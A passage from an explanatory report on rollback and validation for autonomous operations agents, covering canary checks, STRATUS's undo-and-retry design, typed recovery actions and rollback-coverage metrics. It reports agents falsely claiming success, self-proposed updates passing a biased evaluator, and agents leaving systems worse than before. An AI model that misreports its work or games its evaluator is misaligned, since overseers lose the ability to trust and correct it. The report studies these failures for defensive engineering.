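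Li and colleagues report Gandalf's accuracy in 2018 for software on the machines that host customers' programs. Its precision, the share of its alarms that were correct, was 92.4%, and its recall, the share of bad updates that it caught, was 100%. The recall figure means only that no bad update caused a high-impact outage, so Gandalf may have missed smaller faults.

For the services that manage those machines, the published precision is 94.9% and the published recall is 99.8%. Gandalf raised 39 alarms, two of them false, and missed two real faults. It therefore caught 37 of 39 real faults, which is a recall of 94.9% by the usual definition. The published 99.8% is close to the share of all 1,200 or so deployments in which Gandalf didn't miss a fault. That share is much easier to keep high because most deployments are harmless.

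People can also overrule a correct alarm. When Gandalf stopped one update because another component was failing, the team behind the update said, based on past experience, that the failures were unrelated, and the release manager let the update continue. Gandalf stopped it again at the next stage. The team then investigated and found that its update was the cause.

### False alarms at Meta in 2026

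Amazon's article, Kayenta, and Gandalf's results date from 2018 to 2020. KL and colleagues' recent account describes a large system in daily use at Meta that retains much of the older design. Meta releases a change in phases, compares updated servers with unchanged ones, and usually rolls back automatically if a check fails. Some of its deployment systems pause and call an engineer instead.

The newer work is mostly about the quality of the checks. Engineers start to ignore a check that often fails for no good reason, and each unnecessary rollback delays the deployments behind it. Checks also go out of date as services change. Meta's software now labels past results as correct or false, based partly on whether engineers tried the same change again after a rollback. Before editing a check, its owner can test the new version on 30 days of past measurements, including known incidents.

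Over a year, Meta reduced its false-positive rate from 12.1% to 2.7%. Two senior engineers reviewed 500 random failures and found that the automatic labels understated the rate by about 0.5%. KL and colleagues recognise that a check that never fires raises no false alarms, but they publish no recall figure, so it is unclear whether the checks now miss more real regressions.

Most owners never changed the default checks that came with a new service, so improving the defaults did more good overall than helping individual teams write better checks. An organisation that lets agents create services should expect the same and give the defaults particular attention.

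### Faults that validation misses

**Slow leaks.** Suppose the shop's new version fails to release 2 megabytes of memory every minute on a server with 8 gigabytes free. It will crash after nearly three days. After an hour of bake time, the leak has used only 1.5% of the free memory, so no low-memory alarm will go off. Comparing how fast memory use grows on the canary and the control would reveal the leak much earlier.

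Some harm, such as complaints about lost parcels, takes days to reach the shop. Lindon and Kallus (2026), in *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry*, point out that a change can affect when events happen as well as how many there are. If the new version has a more prominent complaints button, complaints may arrive sooner without becoming more common, and the canary will look worse at first. Their method calculates a range for the total difference so far that stays valid however often the team checks, but it does not predict complaints that have yet to arrive.

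The new version might corrupt data, for example by cutting every delivery note to 50 characters. Requests still succeed and pages load quickly, but couriers receive incomplete instructions. To catch this, the shop needs a test that saves a long note and reads it back. Comparing the canary with a control can also fail because both versions normally use the same database. Records that the canary has damaged can cause errors on the control as well, so both failure rates rise and the comparison shows little difference.

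**Rare users.** If the new version fails for every customer on an old tablet that accounts for one request in 1,000, the overall failure rate rises from 0.5% to about 0.6%. Detecting that increase takes nearly two and a half hours, as in the table above. Counting failures separately for each type of device is faster, because ten requests from the tablet arrive in about 17 minutes and all ten fail. But each extra category adds a chance of a false alarm.

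A change to one service can harm another. When the shop raises its address-lookup timeout from 3 seconds to 8, its own failure rate may improve while the address service has trouble handling requests that stay open longer. Amazon's aggregate alarm covers the other services a team owns. Meta goes further by using past measurements to identify which services depend on each other and running those services' checks during a deployment. This could still miss a dependency that has never appeared in past measurements.

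**Simultaneous changes.** Gandalf's scores can point to the wrong update. In one case, a faulty update deleted an important folder without causing any immediate failure. Faults began when a later, harmless update tried to use the folder, and Gandalf attributed them to that later update. Rolling it back would not have restored the folder. Amazon reverses all of a team's deployments in the region, which avoids having to choose one, but also removes good changes and can't undo a faulty deployment that finished a week earlier.

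The cause of a regression is easier to identify when an agent makes changes one at a time. AWS's *REL08-BP05 Deploy changes with automation* lists deploying again quickly without any bake time among common mistakes. An agent that makes a change every ten minutes and watches each one for an hour will be watching six changes at once.

### Why the executor should not judge its own change

An agent's statement that a change worked is weak evidence, because whatever misled the agent while it acted can also make its report wrong. This happened to the coding agent that moved files into a folder it had failed to create. Agents in Li's tests usually reported success even when they had produced a duplicate.

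The same problem affects a service's own measurements. If the new version catches an error and returns an empty page marked "success", its error count goes down. The shop would do better to have a separate program place a test order and check the result in the database. STRATUS and GuardedAct both use health checks after a repair, and those checks also need to be independent of the service's own measurements.

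*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* includes a November 2026 simulation of what happens when agents propose updates to themselves and the evaluator favours new versions. Each run, or campaign, has ten proposed updates, each equally likely to be good or harmful. A good update raises the true score by 0.25 and a harmful one lowers it by 0.10, on a scale from 0 to 1. An update should pass only if it improves the score by at least 0.05.

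The evaluator adds a fixed bonus to every update's measured improvement. One acceptance rule allows only for random variation in the evaluator's scores. The other, calibrated rule also compares the evaluator with a trusted reference on a separate sample and subtracts the estimated bonus, with a margin for uncertainty. The table shows how many of 3,000 campaigns accepted at least one harmful update. The counts were the same at all three sample sizes tested.

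| Evaluator's bonus | Apparent effect of a harmful update | Face-value rule | Calibrated rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | +0.15 | 2,997 | 0 |

The chosen numbers almost entirely determine the result. A harmful update passes the face-value rule once the bonus lifts its apparent effect above 0.05. By chance, about three of every 3,000 campaigns contain no harmful updates, so the rule probably failed in every campaign where it could. Collecting more data didn't help, because a larger sample only measures the biased score more precisely.

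Calibration requires a lot of data. With 5,000 observations for the evaluation and another 5,000 for the calibration, the calibrated rule accepted only 53% to 76% of the good updates. With 20,000 for each, it accepted all of them. Calibration also fails if the calibration sample is unrepresentative. In another test, the evaluator's bonus was 0.25 in the real evaluation but only 0.05 in the calibration sample, and the calibrated rule accepted a harmful update in all 3,000 campaigns.

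This simulation included no AI agents, so it doesn't estimate how biased real evaluators are. It does show why checking an evaluator only on average may not be enough. An update can change how an agent presents its work, and an evaluator that favors the new style will score that update too high. The paper therefore recalibrates the evaluator for each update and keeps the final test data from the agent that proposes the change. It also forbids the agent to modify itself during the canary, because the version under observation would no longer be the one that passed.

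When the evidence is too weak to show either improvement or harm, the paper keeps the old version but records the result as inconclusive, since the update may deserve a larger test. Extending an ordinary test until it passes would bring back the problem of repeated checking, so a team that wants the option to extend a test should choose a sequential test from the start.

### Detecting the fault before the way back expires

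A rollback is possible only if

time until the fault appears + time to detect it + time to decide and start < time the way back lasts

Suppose the shop suffers a fault like the one in Azure's networking software, which appears 72 hours after the change. The shop's monitoring takes three hours to identify the cause, and the on-call engineer takes another hour to respond, so the rollback starts 76 hours after the change. If the shop deletes snapshots after three days, it deleted the one it needs four hours before the rollback starts. In a blue/green deployment with a one-day bake time, the old environment shut down two days before the first symptom.

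A slow rollout requires keeping backups for longer than the bake time of a single stage. If a worldwide deployment takes five business days, the first region may have received the change a week before the last. If a fault then appears only in the last region, as one did in an Azure deployment in France, the team may want to reverse the change everywhere. By then, daily backups that expire after six days would no longer include a copy of the first region from before the change. The retention period should therefore run from the first stage until the end of the last stage's bake time, with extra time for detection and response.

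A snapshot becomes less useful as it ages. If the shop takes 2,000 orders a day and restores its database to the state of 76 hours earlier, it loses about 6,300 orders unless it can replay them. The old program may still be available long after restoring the old data has become unacceptable. For a change that could corrupt data, the shop should therefore set a second, shorter limit based on how much later work it is willing to lose, and choose checks that can find the damage within that limit. Saving and rereading a test delivery note takes seconds, while waiting for couriers to complain could take days.

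## Undoing a failed change and trying again

When a change fails its checks, the executor can run the rollback that the team prepared. If the change added a feature, work can then stop until somebody has investigated the failure. If it was meant to repair a fault, rolling it back restores the fault, and customers are still affected. The executor then has to try a different repair, and the chance of success depends partly on whether the rollback undid everything the first attempt changed.

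*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents a repair system that undoes each failed attempt before it starts the next. STRATUS divides the work among four agents: one detects failures, one diagnoses them, one plans and carries out repairs, and one undoes repairs that fail. Fixed code decides which agent runs next, and the detection and diagnosis agents can't change anything. Under a safety rule called Transactional No-Regression, STRATUS keeps a repair only if it leaves the system being repaired no worse than before.

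### Measuring whether a repair made things worse

STRATUS needs a number for how bad the situation is. It calculates the severity *μ* of a state *s* as

*μ*(*s*) = *w*₁ × alerts + *w*₂ × broken service commitments + *w*₃ × unhealthy machines

Severity is a weighted sum of the number of alerts, broken service commitments (promises such as a maximum response time) and unhealthy machines. The operators choose the weights, and a total outage has infinite severity. If the online shop sets the weights to 1, 2 and 3, then four alerts, one broken commitment and two unhealthy machines give a severity of 4 + 2 + 6 = 12.

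STRATUS treats a repair as a transaction, a group of up to 20 commands that it keeps or undoes as a whole:

1. The repair agent records the current state.
2. It runs the commands one after another.
3. It measures the severity again. If the system is running and the severity is no higher than before, the repair stays. Otherwise the undo agent restores the recorded state.

The test comes only at the end, which leaves room for repairs that make things worse before they help. Chen and colleagues give these examples:

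| Repair | Severity during the repair | Decision | Severity other agents see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty a failing machine and start replacements | 12 → 18 → 9 | Keep | 12 → 9 |
| Upgrade a service | 15 → 22 → 11 | Keep | 15 → 11 |
| Upgrade a service to a faulty version | 15 → 24 → 30 | Undo | 15 → 15 |

In the first repair, the agent stops new work from reaching the machine, moves the running programs off it, and then starts extra copies elsewhere. Capacity drops until those copies are ready, so severity peaks at 18 before falling to 9. In the last repair, the agent stops every copy of a service, switches it to a faulty version, and starts three copies, which fail. Severity doubles from 15 to 30, so the undo agent restores the old version.

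### Why severity cannot rise from one repair to the next

The guarantee depends on three assumptions:

- Only one agent can change the system at a time.
- The undo restores the recorded state exactly.
- No repair has more than 20 commands.

Let *b* be the severity when STRATUS first detects the failure. Chen and colleagues prove by induction that the severity never exceeds *b* between repairs. It equals *b* at the start. Suppose it is at most *b* at some point. If an agent only reads from the system, the severity doesn't change. If STRATUS makes a repair and keeps it, the severity is no higher than it was just before, so it is still at most *b*. If STRATUS undoes the repair, the system returns to its earlier state, where the severity was at most *b*.

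The paper also describes the severity as steadily decreasing, but the rule doesn't ensure this. A repair that leaves the severity at 12 passes the test, even if it has only replaced one problem with another.

The proof doesn't use the limit of 20 commands, which is meant to keep each repair short and simple. Chen and colleagues chose it after an experiment that limited the total number of steps agents could take on a set of detection, diagnosis and repair problems. With GPT-4o, the success rate rose from 0% with three steps to about 54% with ten, and levelled off after about 15. The limit therefore reflects how many steps the agents needed, and the experiment didn't measure the risk of running 20 commands.

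### The undo stack and the commands STRATUS refuses

STRATUS records its changes on a stack, a list from which it always takes the newest entry first. Suppose an agent raises the shop's address-lookup timeout from 3 seconds to 8 and then to 12. The stack then holds the old values 3 and 8, with 8 on top. The undo agent restores 8 and then 3. If it restored them in the opposite order, the timeout would end up at 8 seconds instead of the original 3.

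The stack holds only the objects that the agent changed, so an undo leaves the rest of the system alone. The undo agent works through every entry mechanically, but Chen and colleagues are exploring a version in which a language model chooses which changes to undo. This could keep the useful part of a failed repair, but the proof would no longer apply as it stands, because it relies on restoring the whole starting state.

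STRATUS can undo a failed change only if every command in it is reversible, so it blocks irreversible commands or converts them into reversible ones. For example, it doesn't let agents delete a namespace, which in Kubernetes can hold an entire application. When an agent tries to delete a file, STRATUS moves the file to a backup volume instead. It also rejects chains of shell commands, because it can check single commands more reliably, and tells agents to do a dry run where Kubernetes supports one. It blocks interactive commands because an agent can't take part in the session. Without these restrictions, about one in ten of GPT-4o's commands would have left the system hanging.

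A repair can pass the severity test without fixing the failure, so STRATUS uses three more checks to decide when to stop. The original alert must have cleared, test requests must succeed, and all components must be healthy. In one problem, a service was running the wrong program file. Every component looked healthy, but 115 of 117 test requests failed, so STRATUS kept trying. After it corrected the file, all 120 test requests succeeded.

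### How much the undo helped

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on 13 repair problems from AIOpsLab, a benchmark that introduces faults into small cloud applications. They also tested a version without retries and a version whose retries started from whatever state the last attempt had left. All three versions used GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

| Version | Problems solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
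| Undo and retry | 9 of 13 (69.2%) | 812 s |
| Retry without undo | 3 of 13 (23.1%) | 1,222 s |
| One attempt | 2 of 13 (15.4%) | 73 s |

STRATUS solved one more problem when it could retry after a failed repair, and another six when it could also undo the failed repair first. Chen and colleagues explain that failed repairs damage the system further, so without an undo, each new attempt starts from a worse state. STRATUS retried at least once in over 80% of the problems and at least five times in over 30%. The best of the other agents they tested solved 46.2% of the problems.

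Thirteen problems are a small sample, and the result also depends on the model's settings. The success rate ranged from 33.3% to 69.2% depending on the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is. The published 69.2% is the highest of the five results. Changing the temperature therefore made a difference of up to 36 percentage points, compared with 46 for removing the undo.

On the second benchmark, ITBench, STRATUS solved 9 of 18 problems whether or not it could undo failed changes before retrying, compared with 2 when it had only one attempt. In eight of the problems, the injected fault disappeared when the agent restarted the affected program, because the software that injected the fault didn't recognise the restarted copy. Chen and colleagues point out that restarting wouldn't fix a lasting fault such as a wrong setting. They also argue that repairs without an undo may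 leave damage that triggers no alert, but the benchmark couldn't detect such damage.

These experiments measured how often agents repaired a fault, but not how often agents that could not undo their changes left the system worse, which is the harm the safety rule should prevent.

The description of the retries also differs slightly from the formal rule. Under the rule, STRATUS keeps a repair that lowers the severity from 12 to 9 even if the failure continues. In the account of the experiment, it returns to the original state after an unsuccessful attempt, which would discard the agent's progress if it had fixed one of two faults in the shop.

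### Newer tests on harder problems

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested STRATUS with a newer model. Several of STRATUS's developers also worked on this benchmark, which has 90 problems and checks the live system instead of relying on alerts. It also hides the software that injects faults, so a restart loop like the one on ITBench shouldn't be enough. Some runs add noise, meaning brief unrelated disturbances such as a program that crashes and recovers by itself.

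| Agent and model | Repaired without noise | Repaired with noise |
|---|---|---|
| STRATUS, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 61.1% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.6% | 76.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 63.7% | 61.9% |
| STRATUS, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 41.9% |

Without noise, STRATUS beat Claude Code, a general coding agent that used the same model, by only about eight of 270 runs. Clark and colleagues attribute the lead to undo and retry, but they didn't test STRATUS without undo, so the reason is uncertain.

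STRATUS often ran out of time when there was noise. When its first diagnosis was wrong, it averaged 3.8 repair attempts without noise but only 1.6 with it. Retrying is useful only if there is time to run another repair, check it and perhaps undo it.

*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests agents under much heavier pressure, introducing about 60 faults in an hour, with around six active at once. Each fault lasts between four and twelve minutes, and some come from code changes that passed the usual tests. The agents can roll back a service, change its settings or write a new patch. None of the ten methods repaired more than 2.4% of the faults in time. In seven of the 19 combinations of method and model, customers received worse service than if the agents had done nothing, although in two of those seven the difference was less than 4%.

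STRATUS was not among the ten methods. The benchmark also deliberately has far more faults than a normal hour of operation. One agent resolved 16.7% of faults from start to finish in runs with only five faults, compared with none in the full test, but those shorter runs also differed in other ways.

Two runs from the benchmark show how much the order of attempts can matter. In both, somebody had pointed a service at a faulty version, and the right response was to roll it back. In the first, an agent did so three minutes after the fault began, and the service recovered. In the second, Claude Code identified the right service but first tried two ineffective setting changes and a patch that the benchmark's safety rules rejected. It reached the rollback two minutes before the fault was due to end, too late for the repair to take effect.

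### What the guarantee leaves out

STRATUS's proof covers the severity between repairs, but customers also experience the peak of 18 during the repair. If that peak lasts four minutes, the repair adds (18 − 12) × 4 = 24 severity-minutes of harm. Severity then falls to 9, which is 3 points lower than before the repair, so it takes another eight minutes to offset that harm.

A failed repair has no such benefit. If the faulty upgrade raises the severity from 15 to 24 for two minutes and to 30 for three, it adds 9 × 2 + 15 × 3 = 63 severity-minutes. STRATUS allows up to nine retries, so ten such failures would add 630 severity-minutes, although the severity between repairs would stay at 15. A repair that takes the whole shop offline still satisfies the guarantee if the undo brings the shop back.

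Chen and colleagues rely on the 20-command limit to keep this period short, but a single command can take a second or several minutes. An executor could also stop a repair as soon as conditions get worse. *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations* (2026) describes a controller that saves the state before certain changes, watches for a regression in the following seconds and reverts the change if it detects one. It also gives the agent the reason, for use in the next attempt. If such a controller tolerated no increase in severity, it would interrupt the useful repair that goes from 12 to 18 to 9. A severity limit of 20 would let that repair finish and stop the faulty upgrade at 24.

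The severity formula also counts only alerts, broken commitments and unhealthy machines. An agent could make the shop's customer database readable by anyone on the internet without causing any of these. The formula also gives every alert the same weight, so a warning about disk space adds as much as one about failed payments. Chen and colleagues combine three final checks because each is weak on its own, but all three would still miss the exposed database.

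### When the undo is not exact

The proof assumes a perfect undo, which is hard to provide. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an application's own data and its effects on outside systems may need more complicated compensation. They expect Kubernetes controllers to help, but most controllers in the Acto tests had bugs that could prevent this kind of recovery.

When undo is imperfect, each retry adds another chance that an undo will fail. In the GuardedAct experiments, 90% of rollbacks succeeded. If STRATUS had the same rate and each undo were independent, all nine undos between ten attempts would succeed 39% of the time (0.9⁹). After a failed undo, the next attempt would start from a damaged state, as in the version of STRATUS that solved three problems.

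Restoring the old settings may also fail to restore the old behaviour. Clark and colleagues include failures in which a system stays overloaded after the original cause is gone. In one, a service waits only 50 milliseconds for an answer and retries up to 30 times. A brief slowdown makes every request time out, and the retries keep the system too busy to answer. If an agent caused such an overload by shortening the shop's timeout, restoring the old value might not end it. The agent might also have to restart the affected services to clear the backlog, and the undo stack contains no such step.

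Effects outside the system are a problem for the retry as well as the undo. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested small open-weight models on tasks such as renewing a subscription, in which an action succeeded but its confirmation never arrived. Repeating the call duplicated the effect in 53.3% of trials. A recovery method that kept its own journal of calls reduced this only to 51.7%. The test gave that method no reverse actions and no way to query the remote service, so it couldn't tell whether the first call had worked. An undo stack has the same limitation if it records only what the agent tried to do.

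The remaining assumption is that nobody else changes the system during a repair. STRATUS's lock controls only its own agents, so a colleague, a deployment pipeline or a program that adds servers when traffic rises can still make changes. The undo could overwrite those changes, as in the experiments with later edits. Chen and colleagues list the lack of support for simultaneous changes as a limitation.

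Other faults can also make the severity test give the wrong result. If a repair lowers the severity by 3 but an unrelated machine fails meanwhile and raises it by 5, STRATUS would undo a good repair. If an unrelated fault ended during a bad repair, STRATUS could keep the bad repair. In Tian and colleagues' three applications, between 39% and 76% of alerts could have come from more than one active fault, so these errors could be common when faults overlap.

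### Limiting what an agent can ask for

STRATUS lets an agent try a wide range of commands and undoes the ones that fail. *Rebooting Microreboot* (Bindschaedler, 2026) restricts the agent to seven types of recovery action, each with a stated way to undo it.

| Action | Stated way back |
|---|---|
| Restart a service | Restart it again |
| Drain a service by sending its traffic elsewhere | Restore the traffic |
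| Restore traffic to a service | Drain it again |
| Cut off an unstable service | Reset the connection to its default |
| Limit the rate of requests | Remove the limit |
| Add or remove *N* copies of a service | Remove or add *N* copies |
| Roll back a configuration | Put back the configuration it replaced |

An agent combines these actions into a plan, and a small trusted program decides whether to run it. The program checks whether the agent has the required permissions, whether another repair is using the same service, and whether the plan stays within the services related to the fault, which it identifies from recent records of which services call one another. If it rejects a plan, it returns the reason, and the agent can revise the plan up to three times. These retries are harmless because a rejected plan never reaches the live system.

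Each plan also specifies whether the trusted program should reverse the completed actions, run compensating actions or stop if the plan fails partway. Organisations can add their own action types, but they must specify how to undo each action and which resources it affects. A person must approve any irreversible action.

Bindschaedler counts a repair as harmful if response times or errors worsen by more than 10% for over 30 seconds, after a five-second allowance for restarts. This definition includes much of the temporary harm that STRATUS's guarantee does not cover. In simulation, agents with unrestricted tools caused harm in 77% of incidents. Restricting them to the seven actions reduced this to 24%, and adding a second agent to review the plans reduced it to 4%.

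In tests on a running application, unrestricted agents caused harm in 27 of 30 incidents, and restricted agents caused none in 30. With the reviewer, there was no harm in 50 incidents, though the true rate could still be as high as 7%. All the agents used GPT-4, so current models may cause harm less often when unrestricted.

The live tests are stronger evidence about avoiding harm than about repairing faults. They created faults with Chaos Mesh, a tool that disrupts a running system. Clark and colleagues criticise this method because such tools imitate symptoms, so the only real repair is to stop the tool. Bindschaedler also found that recovery was only slightly faster than Kubernetes' automatic restart for services that receive outside traffic, at 73.4 seconds compared with 75.1. For other services it was slower, at 23 seconds compared with 10, because the language model needed about 13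 seconds to respond.

Some of the stated inverses restore the old state only in certain circumstances. Removing a rate limit, for example, does so only if there was no limit before. If a colleague had already set a limit of 100 requests a second and the agent lowered it to 50, removing the limit would leave the service less protected than it was at the start.

When an agent has added copies of a service, removing the same number has an advantage over restoring a saved state. Suppose the shop runs three copies, the agent adds two, and an automatic program then adds four more because traffic has risen. Removing two copies leaves seven, while restoring the saved number would leave three, which might be too few for the traffic.

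The seven actions can't express most code or data repairs, so an organisation needs another way to handle a faulty release. Bindschaedler suggests that typed actions and a STRATUS-style undo could work together. For example, an agent could use the seven actions freely but need a saved state for any other action. Nobody has compared the two approaches directly.

### Going back after others have made changes

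Undoing an agent's repair after a few minutes is easier than reversing a release from last week, because reversing the release also removes the fixes and patches that came after it. Papapanagiotou and colleagues call this the Intervening Pull Request Problem, after the pull requests developers use to submit code.

The size of the problem depends on how often the organisation makes changes and how long it takes to notice a fault. If an organisation makes 40 changes a day and starts its rollback 76 hours after a bad one, about 127 other changes will have arrived in the meantime. At 160 changes a day, the number rises to about 507, and the organisation would have to start its rollback within 19 hours to keep it at 127.

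Suppose release 200 of the shop's software miscalculates discounts. By the time anyone notices, the shop has added 12 more changes, one of which stops strangers from reading other people's orders. The shop has four main options:

| Option | Effect on the 12 later changes | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Reinstall release 199 | Removes them all | Exposes customers' orders again |
| Turn off the new discount feature | Keeps them | Works only if the feature has its own flag |
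| Remove only the faulty change | Keeps them | A later change may depend on the removed code |
| Write a fix | Keeps them | The diagnosis or the fix may be wrong |

Papapanagiotou and colleagues favour flags and what they call AI-assisted fix-forward, in which an AI writes and deploys a small patch for the fault. A flag is usually the better first choice if one exists, because it stops the harm quickly and leaves time to write the patch. They say reliability teams must adopt AI-assisted fix-forward, but they give no figures for how often such patches work.

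Removing only the faulty change creates a version that has never run before, even though it resembles a rollback. If one of the 12 later changes calls a function that release 200 introduced, the new version may fail to build. It may also build but calculate something else wrongly, which is harder to notice. The shop should therefore test and canary it like any other new release.

### When going back is still safer

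To roll back, the team has to know which change caused the problem, but not why. Fixing it usually requires knowing both. Chen and colleagues similarly say that finding the root cause can wait until the service is working again.

Current agents often misdiagnose faults. In Clark and colleagues' tests without noise, agents diagnosed between 40% and 73% of problems correctly. They repaired the fault 68% to 89% of the time after a correct diagnosis, and 22% to 62% of the time after a wrong one. A rollback avoids this weakness if the old version is known to work and the team has identified the right change to undo.

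Many incidents begin with a change. Tian and colleagues cite a study of a large cloud service in which code and configuration bugs caused 39.5% of serious incidents. An executor that acts only on symptoms may choose the wrong remedy for such incidents. *ARBITER* (2026) describes a faulty release that uses too much processor time. A controller that responds only to the heavy load may add servers when it should reinstall the previous release.

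Rolling back is the safer default when the fault is doing serious harm, the cause is unclear, and the old version can still read the current data. It is safest soon after the change, when few other changes have followed it. Fixing forward makes more sense when the old version can't read the new data or has a security hole that attackers are already using. It also suits a simple mistake with an obvious correction, such as a wrong tax rate.

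While release 200 is still in its bake time, the shop's team could make a later rollback safer by adding each urgent security patch to release 199 as well. A rollback would then restore the old discount calculation without exposing customers' orders. The team would have to test each patch on both releases, so this is practical only for a few important changes and for a limited time.

### How a hurried fix can fail

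An agent under time pressure may repair the first unusual thing it finds. In one of Clark and colleagues' problems, a shop's website had lost a required setting. STRATUS noticed that a different service had little memory and treated that as the cause, while Claude Code blamed the monitoring software. Neither examined the website. Raising the memory limit does no obvious harm, so it could pass a test that checks only whether the system has become worse. The team would then have an unnecessary change and still have the original fault.

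A fix can also pass its tests and still be faulty. Tian and colleagues' benchmark uses plausible but faulty code changes that all pass the service's unit tests, which check small parts of a program separately. An emergency patch can be faulty in the same way, and a shorter bake time leaves less opportunity to notice. If one model writes both the patch and its tests, it may repeat the same mistake in both. According to Papapanagiotou and colleagues, Google therefore doesn't let the agent that writes the code also write the tests or review the result.

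Each failed fix also makes the next one harder, because the system now has both the original fault and the effects of the failed repair. The closest available comparison is STRATUS's experiment on AIOpsLab. Retrying from the state left by the last attempt, which resembles repeated fix-forward, solved 3 of 13 problems, while undoing the failed attempt before each retry solved 9. The benchmark favoured undoing in one respect, because nobody else was making useful changes that an undo could erase.

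Meanwhile, the original rollback may become less useful as more changes arrive, customers create data that the old version can't read, and snapshots expire. The shop can therefore decide before a release how long anyone may spend on a fix. It might give an agent ten minutes and one attempt, with the rollback ready to start if the fault continues. An agent shouldn't be able to extend that limit by reporting that the next patch will work.

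## Measuring rollback coverage

Gates, rehearsals and canaries each deal with one change, or one kind of change, at a time. An organisation whose agents take thousands of actions a week also needs to know how much of that work it could reverse. Rollback coverage is the share of autonomous actions for which a way back exists:

coverage = actions with a way back / all actions counted

A team has to decide what counts as a rollback and what counts as an action. It might accept a refund as a rollback of a charge, or require exact restoration. It might count every order lookup as an action, or only changes. These decisions can affect the coverage figure more than any improvement to the system.

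### One registry, six coverage figures

Of the 536 tools in the registry that Waghmare and Sufi built for their Reversibility Classes, 333 change nothing (R0), 31 are restorable (R1), 18 are compensable (R2), 39 are hard to recover from (R3) and 115 are irreversible (R4). The table applies three definitions of reversibility. The middle column counts R0 tools as covered, and the right-hand column excludes them.

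| What counts as a way back | All 536 tools | The 203 tools that change something |
|---|---|---|
| Exact restoration | 364 (68%) | 31 (15%) |
| Restoration or compensation | 382 (71%) | 49 (24%) |
| Any recovery, even with outside help or unlimited effort | 421 (79%) | 88 (43%) |

An organisation with these tools could correctly report that 71% of them are harmless, restorable or compensable, or that only 24% of the tools that change something are restorable or compensable. The 24% is more useful for planning rollbacks because a lookup leaves nothing to undo. An agent that only reads would score 100% in the middle column without anyone preparing a rollback. *Always-On Agents* makes a similar distinction in its proposed tests of agents' stored state, separating the requirements that a system can meet by storing nothing from those that take work.

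The registry's figures are based on draft labels for tools, so they are not rates for the actions that agents perform. Each tool counts once, whether an agent calls it 500 times a day or never. An agent's calls may also be easier to reverse than the labels suggest, because Waghmare and Sufi's 58 rules, which cover 40 tools, lower the class for particular arguments.

### Tools available and calls made

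Zhai and colleagues also count tools. Their reversibility ratio for a task *T* is

*ρ*(*T*) = tools that are read-only or exactly reversible / all tools available for *T*

Compensable tools lower the ratio. In Waghmare and Sufi's registry, the nearest equivalent is the 68% in the table above. The ratio depends only on the list of tools, so a team can calculate it before the agent starts.

Zhai and colleagues tested whether tasks with a lower ratio are harder to adapt when a user changes the request partway through. Their agents worked with simulated tools on tasks such as planning an event, and a language model scored the results from 1 to 5. One version of the agent knew about the change from the start. Another learned of it midway, undid its work back to the first action that conflicted with the new request, and continued from there.

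| Reversibility ratio | Knew from the start | Learned midway | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 3.89 | 3.70 | 0.19 |
| 0.75 | 3.83 | 3.06 | 0.77 |
| 0.50 | 3.52 | 2.84 | 0.68 |
| 0.25 | 3.36 | 2.92 | 0.44 |

The agent that knew from the start had nothing to undo, yet its scores also fell as the ratio fell, so the low-ratio tasks must have been harder in other ways. The difference between the two agents' scores is a better measure of how much the late change hurt performance. That difference rose sharply once the task included any tools without an exact inverse, then shrank as the ratio fell further. In this test, the ratio distinguished tasks with no such tools from tasks with some, but among tasks with some, a lower ratio didn't mean a larger loss.

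Zhai and colleagues also state that an agent taking *n* actions will, on average, take at least (1 − *ρ*) × *n* that have an unavoidable cost. This is true only if compensable and irreversible tools make up at least as large a share of the agent's actions as they do of its tool list. With a ratio of 0.5 and 100 actions, the formula gives at least 50 such actions, but an agent might search for flights 98 times and book two.

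Agents tend to read much more than they write. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 recorded runs without an attack, in which agents made 8,761 calls, and about 22% of those calls were writes. The share depends on the task. In the travel tasks, only 6 of 127 calls were writes, so a coverage measure that counts reads would be at least 95% even if nobody could reverse any of the six writes. In the banking tasks, 8 of 27 calls were writes, so the same measure would be at least 70%. Comparing the travel and banking agents by this measure would mostly show which one makes a larger share of read calls.

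### Four levels of coverage

The evidence behind a claimed way back also varies, and a useful report separates four levels:

1. *Declared.* Somebody has named an action that should reverse or compensate for this one.
2. *Checked.* Before acting, the executor confirmed that the saved state, permissions and time for the rollback were in place.
3. *Rehearsed.* The team has also carried out this kind of rollback successfully, recently and under similar conditions.
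4. *Succeeded.* The action went wrong, and the rollback worked.

Suppose the online shop's agent takes 1,000 actions in a week, of which 700 only read data and 300 change something.

| Level | Changes | Share of the 300 changes | Share of all 1,000 actions, counting reads as covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared | 270 | 90% | 97% |
| Checked | 240 | 80% | 94% |
| Rehearsed | 150 | 50% | 85% |
| Succeeded when needed | 15 of 20 | Not comparable | Not comparable |

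The 30 changes with no declared way to undo them are 27 e-mails to customers and three permanent deletions of customer records. Another 30 fail the check. For 20 of them, the saved copy would expire before the end of the bake time, and for the other ten, the agent lacks permission to write the old value back. Another 90 pass the check, but nobody has rehearsed that kind of rollback. The shop could truthfully report rollback coverage of either 97% or 50% for the same week.

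Most changes never need a rollback, so the success rate has a different denominator. In this example, 20 changes turned out to be bad. Two were e-mails with the wrong delivery date, which the team could not unsend. The team tried to reverse the other 18 and succeeded with 15. The success rate is 83% if we count only the attempts, and 75% if we count every change that needed reversing. 75% is the better figure because the customers who received the e-mails were harmed too.

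Twenty cases are also too few for a precise rate. With 15 successful rollbacks out of 20, the 95% confidence interval is about 51% to 91%. The 20 aren't a random sample of the 300, either. Changes that go wrong may be more complicated and harder to reverse, so the shop can't assume that three quarters of its other rollbacks would have worked.

### Weighting by possible harm

Plain coverage treats a typing error on a help page as equal to the loss of a customer database. A team can instead weight each action by the harm it could do if nobody could reverse it:

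weighted coverage = Σ *hᵢ* × *cᵢ* / Σ *hᵢ*

Here *hᵢ* is the possible harm from action *i*, and *cᵢ* is 1 if the action has a way back and 0 if it doesn't. The shop might estimate the harm from its 300 changes like this:

| Changes | Number | Declared way back | Possible harm each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
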